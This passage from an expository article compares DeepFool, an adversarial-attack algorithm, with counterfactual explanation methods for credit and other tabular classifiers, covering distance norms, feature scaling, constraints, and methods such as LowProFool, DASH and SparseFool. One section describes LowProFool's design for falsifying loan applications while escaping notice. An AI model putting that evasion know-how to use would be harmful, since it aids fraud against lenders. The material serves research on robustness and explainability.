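| Methods compared | COMPAS, logistic regression | COMPAS, neural network | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, neural network |
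|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and SCFE | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Carlini–Wagner and SCFE | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| NAE and SCFE | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| DeepFool and C-CHVAE | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| NAE and C-CHVAE | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

How a method searches evidently matters more than whether its inventors meant it to attack or explain. DeepFool ranks features much as SCFE does, and both differ from methods that use a generative network.

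These correlations measure only the order of the changes. In the loan example, SCFE with λ at 0.3 would have a correlation of 1 with DeepFool, even though its changes still leave the applicant refused. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also counted how often two changed cases were close enough to treat as the same, and SCFE again resembled DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. On an artificial dataset with two features and a straight boundary, the points from SCFE and DeepFool coincided.

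With logistic regression, the formulas predict a correlation of 1 on the real datasets too, because both changes are multiples of the same weights. The measured correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 presumably reflect implementation details, such as when Adam stopped. Pawelczyk and colleagues used L2 distance throughout to make the comparison fair, which also helped the methods agree. With the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, the methods would give different answers even for a linear classifier.

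The similarity worried the researchers, who asked whether organisations that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models.

### Fooling and explaining

Many researchers think that fooling a classifier and explaining it are different activities, even if the same calculation serves both. Wachter and colleagues saw two differences themselves. They thought attackers used unsuitable distance measures, and that altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They believed that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original input. They wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) later tried to keep altered images realistic by passing attacks through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

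Browne and Swift reject both differences. Attacks that change only one pixel often succeed, but the colour of one pixel is no reason to call a picture a building, so the number of changed pixels can't be what separates attacks from explanations. Adversarial images can also exist in the physical world. People have printed them and photographed them with poor cameras, and the pictures still fooled the classifier. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. If changing an applicant's race would alter a hiring decision, the counterfactual explains the decision, even though it also gives a reason to disregard that decision.

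Freiesleben replies that meaningful features cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Researchers have designed attacks for tables, for instance by asking experts which features look irrelevant and hiding the changes there. Others have produced counterfactual images that people can interpret. He also thinks a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions, since an applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want a realistic case because it attracts less notice.

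His main criterion is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. DeepFool checks only whether the label has changed, so its output can be a counterfactual, an adversarial example or both.

The same search often produces mistakes on images. Freiesleben points out that possible images vastly outnumber training images, and that training images from different classes lie far apart. A search for the nearest image with another label will therefore probably end in a region the training data doesn't cover, where the classifier's output is unreliable. Tables usually have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and classifiers are often more reliable on unfamiliar rows.

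That makes DeepFool more promising for tables, but part of his argument does not apply to it. He also credits the better results on tables to distance measures that favour changing only a few features and to constraints that keep the new case realistic. The original DeepFool has neither, so it may break the relations between features that make a row believable.

Misclassification is also hard to establish in lending. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that describe the world from those that determine what happens. A picture shows a tennis ball whatever a classifier calls it. When a bank lets a classifier decide on loans, the output determines who gets one, and they argue that there is no independent truth to compare the output with. Even if the label means "will repay", nobody can check whether a hypothetical applicant would. We cannot use Freiesleben's distinction to classify individual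 DeepFool results as explanations or attacks, though it may be right in principle.

Freiesleben's second, less important criterion is that a counterfactual must be the nearest case with a different label. An attacker can accept a case farther away, and may prefer one because it is more likely to fool other classifiers too. By this standard, many of DeepFool's results for curved boundaries are not strictly counterfactuals, because DeepFool often moves the input too far or in the wrong direction. Freiesleben accepts that such cases can still be relevant explanations.

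### What an odd answer is worth

A defender of DeepFool can reply that an explanation of a decision only has to be true of the classifier that made it. Wachter and colleagues provide the basis for this argument. They take their definition of a counterfactual explanation from the theory of knowledge, where one proposed test of knowledge asks whether a person would still believe something if it were false. They adapt this into a statement about a person S's reason q for believing p: if q were false, S would not believe p. Suppose someone trusts a colleague because he is a Capricorn. It is true that she would trust him less if he had another star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty, because the statement is only about her belief.

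In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant would have been approved if she had two more pets. Pets may be irrelevant to repayment, and the approval may be a mistake, but this classifier would still have approved her. A nearest point that looks strange therefore accurately reflects how the classifier behaves.

This reply works well for an auditor, whose job is to find out what the classifier does. Wachter and colleagues say that if the nearest approved case differs in race, the classifier's treatment of that person depends on race. Because DeepFool's answer may not be the nearest, the auditor should restore the changed feature's original value and run the classifier again. In the loan example, DeepFool's final change takes the score to 0.012. Restoring only the original number of late payments lowers the score to about −0.008 and the lender refuses again, so the small change in late payments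 was necessary.

If a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, an auditor can't conclude that the decision doesn't depend on that feature. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends. In their law-school test, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white ones. DeepFool gives somewhat more information about a linear classifier, because it changes every feature with a nonzero weight. For a neural network, an unchanged feature shows at most that the score did not respond to it at the points the search visited. A classifier can also ignore race and still rely on a postcode that correlates with it.

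The usefulness of a DeepFool result also depends on the purpose of the audit. If DeepFool produces a combination of values that no real applicant has, the result is useful for testing whether fraudsters could exploit the classifier, but less useful for learning how the bank treats its actual customers. For systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues expect statistical analysis of many decisions to work better than explanations of single ones.

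A rejected applicant gets less from the reply, and how much she gets depends on which of the three aims she has. If she wants to understand the refusal, a true statement about the classifier helps, as long as she can follow it. If she wants to contest it, an odd answer may be more useful than a sensible one, because a refusal that two more pets would have reversed is easy to challenge.

A true counterfactual may not help a rejected applicant get a loan next time. If it told her that owning two more pets would get her approved, she could acquire them without becoming any more likely to repay. A bank that noticed would have good reason to retrain the classifier, and the advice would stop working. Other counterfactuals are true but describe changes the applicant can't make. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed giving people several different counterfactuals, so that at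 least one might suggest something they could do. DeepFool would need modifications to provide them, such as different starting points or a list of features it must not change.

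## What happens when DeepFool is run on a table

DeepFool treats a case as a list of numbers, any of which can rise or fall by any amount. This is nearly true of pixels but not of the columns in a table. Columns have different units, some hold only whole numbers or categories, and some are fixed or can change in only one direction. DeepFool's formula doesn't include this information, so analysts have to add it, either when they prepare the data or by modifying the algorithm.

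### Units

In the loan example the analyst standardised every column, and DeepFool raised income by 0.4 standard deviations, or £4,000. If she instead recorded income in units of £1,000 rather than £10,000, its weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.08 and every applicant would still get the same score. The squared weights would then add up to 0.0064 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.5664, so the formula would multiply each weight by 0.6 / 0.5664 ≈ 1.06 instead of 0.5. The table shows the resulting changes, converted back to standard deviations, along with those for a unit of £100,000.

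| Feature | Unit of £10,000 | Unit of £1,000 | Unit of £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.4 (£4,000) | +0.008 (£85) | +0.74 (£7,435) |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.64 | −0.006 |
| Years employed | +0.2 | +0.42 | +0.004 |
| Late payments | −0.1 | −0.21 | −0.002 |

Each column of the table gives the exact nearest boundary point under the L2 norm for its choice of units. An applicant given the first column would try to improve everything a little, while the second would prompt her to pay off debt and the third to look for a better-paid job. The effect is large because, with the smaller unit, DeepFool moves income by fewer units relative to the other features, and each unit is also worth less money.

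Rescaling all the columns removes accidents of this kind, but the analyst still has to choose a scale. Standardising treats one standard deviation of income as just as large a change as one standard deviation of debt, which may not match the effort each would take. Stretching each column to run from 0 to 1, another common method, makes the result sensitive to outliers. Suppose every column spans six standard deviations, so that incomes run from £0 to £60,000. Adding one applicant with an income of £600,000 would make the income column ten times as wide. DeepFool's result for the same lender and refused applicant would then move from the first column of the table to the third. The median absolute deviation, which Wachter and colleagues used to scale their distance, barely changes when a single outlier is added.

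### Whole numbers and categories

If one standard deviation is two late payments, a change of −0.1 standard deviations means 0.2 fewer late payments. Rounding to a whole number removes this change, so the lender refuses the applicant again, because DeepFool's 2% overshoot is too small to compensate.

Rounding the other way, to one late payment fewer, keeps the approval but lengthens the change from 0.559 to 0.743. It is better to hold late payments at an allowed value and solve again for the other three features. If the number of late payments stays the same, the shortest change has a length of 0.557, only 2% more than the unrestricted answer's 0.548. With one late payment fewer, the length is 0.682, so the best whole-number answer keeps the number of late payments unchanged. This approach takes much more computation for wide tables, because ten whole-number columns with two candidate values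 each give 1,024 combinations to solve.

Categories cause a larger problem. A neural network needs numbers as input, so analysts usually give each category its own yes-or-no column, a method called one-hot encoding. With the categories "employed", "self-employed" and "unemployed", a self-employed applicant becomes (0, 1, 0). DeepFool changes the three values separately and may return (0.1, 0.95, −0.05), which doesn't match any employment status. The network's score for that point is also unreliable, because no case in the training data had such values.

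The usual remedy is projection, which replaces each value with the nearest allowed one. Numbers outside the permitted range move to its edge, fractions become whole numbers, and the largest of the one-hot columns becomes 1 while the others become 0. GRACE, a later method based on DeepFool, includes a step like this, and Wachter and colleagues needed one when their search returned fractional values for race. In the loan example, projection makes the applicant self-employed again, which removes whatever the three columns contributed to the approval. Making her employed would mean changing two columns by 1 each. This change has an L2 length of √2 ≈ 1.41, more than twice the length of the entire change in the example. Because DeepFool makes small changes, it will rarely switch a category, even when switching would be the easiest way to get approved.

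### Fixed features and one-way changes

A late payment that has already happened can't be undone. The analyst can build this into DeepFool by setting the gradient of that column to zero at every step. The other three features then have to supply the full 0.6 points. Their squared weights add up to 1.16, so income rises by £4,138 instead of £4,000. The whole-number case gives the same answer because late payments stay unchanged there too.

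When a feature such as age can move in only one direction, the analyst can drop any forbidden change from the step and recalculate the changes to the other features. This gives the exact answer for a linear score. With a curved score, DeepFool may need to drop a feature at one point and bring it back at another. Sometimes the remaining features cannot move the score far enough. In that case no counterfactual exists, which means that nothing the applicant could change would have led to an approval.

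### Decision trees

Many classifiers for tabular data combine hundreds of decision trees. A tree's score is flat between jumps, and so is the sum of many trees' scores, so the gradient there is zero. DeepFool's step is then undefined, because it divides by the squared length of the gradient. Gradient-boosted trees have the same problem, since gradient boosting uses gradients only to build the trees. An analyst could train a neural network to imitate the trees, run DeepFool on the network, and check the result on the trees. The check is essential because the two models may have different decision boundaries.

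Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, avoid gradients altogether. They worked at the Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute, Borealis AI, and wanted a way to test and explain credit-scoring models. Their method is a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates over many rounds by selecting and mixing them:

1. Make copies of the applicant and replace some features in each copy with values drawn from the same columns of the training data.
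2. Rate each copy by how much it changes the score for the desired decision, minus penalties for the number of features changed and for the L2 length of the change.
3. If the best copy gets the desired decision, return it.
4. Otherwise keep the best copy and fill the other places with new ones. Each new copy mixes the features of two highly rated copies and then replaces a few values with fresh draws, mainly in features that affected the score in the previous round.
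5. Go back to step 2. If the penalties prevent the search from finding an answer, reduce them.

The search needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on decision trees. It can't draw a value of 1.75 late payments from the training data, because no applicant had that number. For categorical features, the algorithm turns the one-hot columns into a single code, draws a new value, and converts it back.

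This solves the problems of rounding and categories, but the combination of values may still be impossible. Hashemi and Fathi recognise that drawing each value separately ignores relations between features, and they add a later processing step to deal with them. The search also stops at the first success, which may be much farther away than the nearest one. Because the draws are random, the same applicant can get different explanations on different runs. DeepFool is not random and cannot jump to a distant value.

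### An attack designed to escape notice

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, adapted attacks to tables for a different purpose. Their attacker is a bank customer who lies on a loan application and wants to avoid suspicion. A bank employee who checks the form will look closely at income, so the customer should falsify something that seems unimportant, such as the number of pets. Their algorithm, LowProFool (for "low profile"), therefore penalises changes to features that an expert would check. It minimises

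L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

Here L is the classifier's error with respect to the desired label t, and v lists how closely an expert would look at each feature. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature's change by its entry in v, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm follows the gradient of this sum for a fixed number of steps and keeps every feature within the range found in the data. It then returns the point that changed the decision and whose change has the smallest weighted length.

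*TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, describes LowProFool as an updated version of DeepFool. The two share an inventor, Pascal Frossard, but DeepFool steps to a linearised boundary, whereas LowProFool minimises a loss for missing the target plus a penalty for distance. LowProFool's search is closer to the one Wachter and colleagues proposed.

For a linear score, the weights in v have the same effect as units. Making income's weight ten times as large as the others is the same as recording income in units ten times smaller, and would cut the £4,000 raise to £85. This weighting is useful for fraud, but an explanation needs the reverse. The applicant wants to hear about income and debt, which she and the bank both consider relevant, and a list of small changes to unimportant features would hide the main reason for the refusal. An analyst could instead give low weights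 to features the applicant can reasonably change and high weights to the rest.

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool and DeepFool on neural networks trained on four financial datasets, using 250 test cases from each. They calculated v from each feature's correlation with the outcome. The table gives the share of cases in which each attack changed the decision, followed by the average L2 length of the successful changes, unweighted and weighted by v.

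| Dataset | DeepFool: success | Length | Weighted | LowProFool: success | Length | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 | 94% | 0.344 | 0.039 |
| Credit card default | 99.6% | 0.023 | 0.005 | 85.6% | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| Australian Credit | 100% | 0.500 | 0.263 | 96.8% | 0.710 | 0.210 |
| Lending Club | 99.6% | 0.107 | 0.024 | 94.4% | 0.124 | 0.014 |

LowProFool's changes were larger overall, but it made only small changes to the features that correlate most with the outcome. An auditor would be interested that these changes still flipped the decision in most cases, because it means the networks must rely partly on other features. The fast gradient sign method, which DeepFool had already outperformed on images, failed on every case in two of the datasets.

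It is less clear that LowProFool's changes would escape notice. No experts examined the altered applications, and the weighted length is what LowProFool itself minimises. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks on five datasets using four other measures. One of these, sensitivity, gives more weight to changes in features that normally vary little. On these measures, LowProFool's changes were more noticeable overall than those of DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

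DeepFool's success rate of almost 100% also needs qualification. Ballet and colleagues counted any change of decision as a success, and they removed two of the main difficulties by dropping features with unordered categories and treating whole numbers as continuous. Later attacks do more to respect constraints on the features. For example, *TabAttackBench* describes CAPGD, which adjusts each gradient step to satisfy them.

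### How often DeepFool breaks the rules

Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, tested DeepFool with categories and constraints included. They compared it with eight other existing methods and with DASH, a search method of their own. The classifiers were neural networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and the researchers trained three versions of each on every dataset. For each network they chose 50 cases and looked for changes that would reverse the decision, under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. This gave 9,000 queries per method. They scaled numerical features to between 0 and 1 and set different rules for each dataset:

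- In Adult, age, race, sex and native country are fixed, along with a statistical weight from the census. Education can only increase. One-hot encoding expands the table to 108 columns.
- In COMPAS, age and the number of previous offences can only increase.
- In Give Me Some Credit, which concerns borrowers who fall behind on payments, age, the number of dependants and three counts of late payments are fixed. Income can only rise, and two measures of debt can only fall.
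- In HELOC, which concerns credit secured on a home, an external risk rating can only increase, and two measures of the debt burden can only fall.

Every feature also had to stay within its range in the training data, and each group of one-hot columns had to contain a single 1. Pal and colleagues counted a result as valid if it got the desired decision and obeyed all the rules. They did not require whole numbers, so a valid result could contain 2.3 previous offences.

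DeepFool ran for up to 50 iterations with the usual 2% overshoot, without the rules or any limits on the range of its values. FAB, a related attack that repeatedly pulls its result back toward the original case, received only the ranges. Both changed the decision in at least 90% of queries on every dataset, but most of the results broke the rules. DeepFool gave valid results for 10.8% of all 9,000 queries, the lowest rate of the ten methods, compared with 33.1% for FAB and 99.4% for DASH. The table shows the results for networks with eight layers.

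| Dataset | DeepFool changes the decision (L2) | DeepFool valid, L1 | DeepFool valid, L2 | FAB valid, L1 | FAB valid, L2 | DASH valid, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100% | 60% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 98% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| HELOC | 100% | 35% | 1% | 98% | 96% | 100% |

DeepFool's validity rate across all depths was 31.6% under L1, 0.5% under L2 and 0.4% under L-infinity. Low rates were almost inevitable under L2 and L-infinity because those versions change every column that affects the score, and even a slight change to a fixed column such as age makes the result invalid.

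Under L1, the shortest step to a flat boundary changes only the feature with the largest gradient. The result then depends mainly on whether the rules allow that feature to change. On Adult, the rules often allowed this, and 99% of DeepFool's results were valid with two layers. The median L1 length there was 0.241, versus 0.237 for DASH, and DeepFool took about a tenth of a millisecond. On Give Me Some Credit, validity was 30% with two layers and at most 1% with more, presumably because the feature with the largest gradient was often one of the fixed counts of late payments.

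HELOC has no categories or fixed features. Under L2, FAB's counterfactuals were valid in 87 to 100% of cases, depending on the depth, compared with 1 to 4% for DeepFool. FAB did not account for the permitted directions either, but changes that improve a credit decision usually go in those directions anyway, toward a better risk rating and less debt. Most of DeepFool's failures on this dataset therefore probably came from values outside the permitted range, which would be the easiest failures to prevent.

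Attacks can produce valid results if they are given the rules and a way to repair categories. Pal and colleagues combined projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed distance, with a search for the smallest distance that works. They gave it the permitted range of each feature and projected the categories at the end. Its results were valid in 93.6% of queries, but often far from the original case. On Adult under L2, its changes had a median length of about 1.44 at each depth, compared with 0.23 to 0.65 for DASH. Switching one category produces a change of length 1.41, so the search apparently switched a category when a smaller numerical change would have been enough.

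DASH keeps to the rules throughout the search by correcting each new point to fit them before evaluating it. In each round it tries changes to single features, including every permitted switch of category, and then takes gradient steps from the most promising results. Under L2, each gradient step is initially almost the same as DeepFool's, and DASH then tries shorter and longer versions of it. After at most ten rounds, it searches back toward the original case with the categories held fixed. The median query took 0.061 seconds, so following the rules need not make the search slow.

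These comparisons favour DASH in some ways. Its developers chose the tests and wrote their own versions of the competing methods. They also didn't test a DeepFool that keeps values within range and leaves fixed columns alone, so the 10.8% applies to the unmodified algorithm. However, they checked DASH against an exact solver, which can prove that no shorter valid change exists and did so for 3,448 queries on the networks with up to eight layers. DASH found a valid change for all of these queries and came within 1% of the minimum in 82.7% of them. The solver also found four cases in which no permitted change would have reversed the decision.

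DeepFool's valid results under L1 are usually close to the shortest possible. On the L1 queries with a proven minimum, 334 of its 1,071 results were valid. Their median length was 2.2% above the minimum, although the worst was more than twice as long as necessary.

Pal and colleagues also tested the methods on handwritten digits from MNIST, where the only constraint was that pixels stay within their range. For 97 to 99% of the images, depending on the norm, FAB came within 5% of the shortest change that any tested method found. DASH did so for 45 to 61%. DASH's large advantage on tables therefore seems to depend on their categories and constraints.

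The number of features that changed depended on the norm. Under L1, DeepFool's valid results typically changed one or two features. Under L2, only 13 of its 750 results on HELOC were valid, and these typically changed all 23 features. DASH and FAB usually changed 21 of the 23 under L2, so enforcing the rules did little to shorten the explanations.

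## Why the nearest point changes every feature

DeepFool's answer for the refused applicant raises her income by £4,000 and changes her debt, her years of employment and her late payments. On a table with 23 columns, it would typically change all 23. The main criticism of DeepFool as an explanation tool is that people cannot use such a long list of changes. Wachter and colleagues complained in 2017 that most attacks "favour making small changes to many variables" when an explanation should change only a few.

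DeepFool measures changes with the L2 norm by default, so the nearest point on the boundary almost always differs from the original in every feature. Under the L1 norm, the same algorithm changes one feature at each step.

### Three norms on one refusal

The lender's weights are 0.8 for income, −0.6 for debt, 0.4 for years employed and −0.2 for late payments, and the applicant needs another 0.6 points. The shortest change under L2 is a multiple of the weights, so a feature stays the same only if its weight is exactly zero. Training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero unless the engineer encourages it.

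Minimizing the L2 norm spreads the change across features. If the applicant got all 0.6 points from income, her income would have to rise by 0.75 standard deviations. Reducing her late payments by 0.01 standard deviations would add 0.002 points, so her income could rise by 0.0025 less. The squared length of the change would fall from 0.5625 to 0.7475² + 0.01² ≈ 0.5589. A small change to a feature that hasn't yet been changed adds very little to the squared length, so the shortest change uses every feature that helps at all.

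Under L1 the same swap makes the change longer, because 0.7475 + 0.01 is more than 0.75. A unit of change adds the same length in every column, and income gives the most points per unit, so the shortest change uses income alone. The L-infinity length is the largest single change. Once income has moved by 0.3, the other features can also move by 0.3 without adding length, so they all do. The distance is 0.3 because the sizes of the weights add up to 2, and 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

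| | Shortest under L2 | Shortest under L-infinity | Shortest under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.4 (£4,000) | +0.3 (£3,000) | +0.75 (£7,500) |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Years employed | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Late payments | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Features changed (L0) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| L1 length | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| L2 length | 0.548 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| L-infinity length | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

All three changes bring the score to exactly zero. The one-feature change is the easiest to describe, but it requires a raise nearly twice as large as the L2 change does and is 37% longer in L2 terms. How much longer it is depends on the weights. If one feature has a much larger weight than the rest, changing it alone is barely longer than the L2 change. With twenty equal weights, the one-feature change is √20 ≈ 4.5 times as long.

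With L1, the explanation can also change abruptly with details such as the units of a feature. If income is measured in units of £1,000, debt has the largest weight, so the L1 answer leaves income unchanged and cuts debt by a full standard deviation.

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that under L1, two people with nearly identical applications may get explanations based on entirely different features, which they could consider unfair. Suppose a neural network's gradient is 0.80 for income and −0.79 for debt at the first applicant, and 0.79 and −0.80 at the second. If both score 0.6 points below the approval threshold and no other feature matters, the smallest L1 change is to raise income by 0.75 for the first and to cut debt by 0.75 for the second. Under L2, the changes in income and debt are (0.380, −0.375) for the first and (0.375, −0.380) for the second,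 so both get practically the same advice.

### DeepFool's formula for other norms

DeepFool's inventors anticipated other norms. The Lp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so L1 and L2 are special cases. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a general step, which for an applicant who needs a higher score is

rⱼ = |f(x)| · |wⱼ|^(q−1) · sign(wⱼ) / Σₖ |wₖ|^q, where q = p/(p − 1)

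Here wⱼ is the gradient for feature j. When p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula gives the usual step. As p approaches infinity, q approaches 1 and the exponent q − 1 approaches 0, so in the limit every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

The paper states a formula for every p ≥ 1, but the formula divides by zero at p = 1, so the L1 step is the limit as p approaches 1 from above. As p approaches 1, q grows without bound, and raising the gradients to ever higher powers makes the largest one dominate. The table shows this for the refused applicant.

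| p | q | Income | Debt | Years employed | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | +0.48 | −0.27 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| 1.1 | 11 | +0.719 | −0.041 | +0.0007 | −0.0000007 |
| limit at 1 | infinite | +0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any p above 1, every feature still changes, even if only negligibly. If two features tie for the largest gradient, the limit as p approaches 1 splits the change equally between them, although changing either one alone would be just as short under L1. To get the sparser answer, a program should therefore pick one of them instead of computing the formula with p close to 1.

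With more than two classes, the norm can also affect which class DeepFool reaches. For the Lp norm, DeepFool divides each score gap by the Lq norm of the gradient difference, so the nearest class under L2 may not be the nearest under L1.

These steps are the shortest possible for a linear score. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, and Pal and colleagues proved that the L1, L2 and L-infinity steps are exact as long as the whole step stays within one piece. Longer steps are more likely to cross into another piece, and the L1 step is usually longer than the L2 step in Euclidean distance.

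On a curved boundary, repeated L1 steps can change several features, because the feature with the largest gradient may differ from one step to the next. For example, if the loop starts at (3, 1.8) with the same circular boundary of radius 2, the gradient is (6, 3.6), so the first step reduces x₁ by 1.373. At the new point the gradient is (3.25, 3.6), so the second step reduces x₂ by 0.524. Two more steps reduce x₁ again, and the loop ends close to (1.540, 1.276), at an L1 distance of about 1.98 from the starting point.

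Changing x₁ alone would also have worked, but it would have required a change of 2.13. The nearest point under L1 is (1.414, 1.414), which is 1.97 away and differs from the start in both features. Minimising L1 therefore does not always minimise the number of changed features. It does for a linear score with no limits on the features, because changing one feature is always enough.

### One network, three distances

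Wachter and colleagues tested the choice of distance on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. It uses three features: race, grade average before law school, and score on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. The researchers asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average predicted grade, which the network represents as zero. They kept the same network and the same search but used three distances:

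- the squared L2 distance on the raw columns
- the squared L2 distance with each column scaled by its standard deviation
- the L1 distance with each column divided by its median absolute deviation

The dataset records race as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. Each cell in the table gives the grade average, the exam score and the race code.

| Original student | Raw L2 | Scaled L2 | Weighted L1 |
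|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 |
| 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 |
| 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
| 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 |
| 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |

Under raw L2, the exam scores barely change because they cover a much wider range than the other two columns, so a meaningful change in the exam score counts as a long distance. The search changes the grade average slightly and gives race a meaningless value such as 0.9 or −1.0. With scaling, most of the change is in the exam score, but all three features still change. Under weighted L1, the grade average stays the same for all five students.

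The race codes remained fractional under all three distances, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. This made the faults of raw L2 more obvious. With fractional race codes ruled out, the search gave one student a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4, although American grade averages normally run from 0 to 4.

With race restricted to whole numbers, the other two distances gave similar results. For the student in the first row, the explanation under scaled L2 was a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0, while under weighted L1 only the exam score changed, also to 34.0. Leaving the grade average unchanged therefore made the explanations shorter, and it changed the required exam score by at most 0.8 points across the five students. These shorter explanations changed one feature for the three white students and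 two features, including race, for the two black students.

The experiment is small, and it changed the scaling along with the norm, so it does not isolate the effect of L1. A table with three features is also easy to explain under any norm. In the researchers' other example, a network predicts the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They used weighted L1 and kept every feature within its range in the training data. Of the three explanations they print, two change only the insulin level and one changes insulin and glucose. They did not run L2 on this dataset for comparison.

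### When one feature runs out of room

L1 puts the whole change into one feature, which may not be able to move far enough. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested this on images in *SparseFool*. The L1 version of DeepFool fooled the VGG-16 network on almost 100% of ImageNet photographs while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. But many of the new pixel values lay outside the range from 0 to 255, and when the researchers moved these to the nearest legal value, the success rate fell to 13%. This correction affects L2 attacks much less because they change each pixel only slightly.

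Correcting the values inside DeepFool's loop did not help, and the loan example suggests why. Suppose the analyst caps income at 0.5 standard deviations above the applicant's current income. The L1 step would raise income by 0.75, but the cap limits the increase to 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.2. Income still has the largest gradient, so each later step raises it again, the cap undoes the increase, and the score stays at −0.2.

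SparseFool, which two of DeepFool's inventors helped develop, avoids this by remembering which features have reached their limits:

1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool from the current point to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient at that boundary point and replace the boundary with the flat surface that passes through the point at right angles to the gradient.
3. Return to the current point. Choose the feature with the largest gradient and move it until the case reaches the flat surface or the feature reaches its limit.
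4. If the case has not reached the surface, exclude that feature and repeat step 3 with the next largest gradient.
5. If the classifier still gives the original label, go back to step 1 from the new point.

In the loan example, raising income by 0.5 adds 0.4 points. Debt has the next largest weight, and lowering it by 0.33 adds the remaining 0.2. This solution changes two features and has an L1 length of 0.83, the shortest possible with the cap.

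For a linear classifier, one pass is enough. Neural networks often need several, because their boundaries are flat only locally and a large change to one feature can move the case to where the flat approximation no longer holds. Modas and colleagues found that it helps to aim somewhat past the boundary, so they multiply the distance to the boundary point by a factor λ of at least 1. A larger λ makes the search faster and more likely to succeed, but it changes more features.

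The researchers compared SparseFool with two earlier sparse attacks, JSMA and the one-pixel attack. JSMA picks pixels by how strongly they affect the output. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search to change a fixed number of pixels, and the researchers raised that number until the attack succeeded. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image. Every attack succeeded on at least 95% of the images, although the researchers ran the one-pixel attack on only 100 because it was slow.

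| Network and images | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.28 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.73 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

On CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, SparseFool changed 11 to 13 pixels, while the one-pixel attack changed about two. Modas and colleagues say their solutions are often not the sparsest because SparseFool minimises L1 on a flat approximation instead of the number of changed features. They accepted this in exchange for speed. Finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

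This trade-off is different for tables because they have fewer features to combine. There are about 179 million ways to choose up to three pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, but only 1,350 ways to choose up to three features from a table with twenty columns. An analyst could search every combination for a single applicant and find a sparser answer than SparseFool's. If the classifier's decision boundary is curved, the analyst would still have to search for a crossing separately for each combination.

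SparseFool's limits would also be useful on tables because they can express restrictions other than the range of a pixel, as Modas and colleagues point out. An analyst could fix a column by setting both of its limits to the current value, or allow only increases by setting just the lower limit to that value. This would prevent many of the rule violations that make DeepFool's results invalid. Whole numbers and categories would still need separate treatment, and the researchers tested SparseFool only on images.

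### Penalties that set changes to zero

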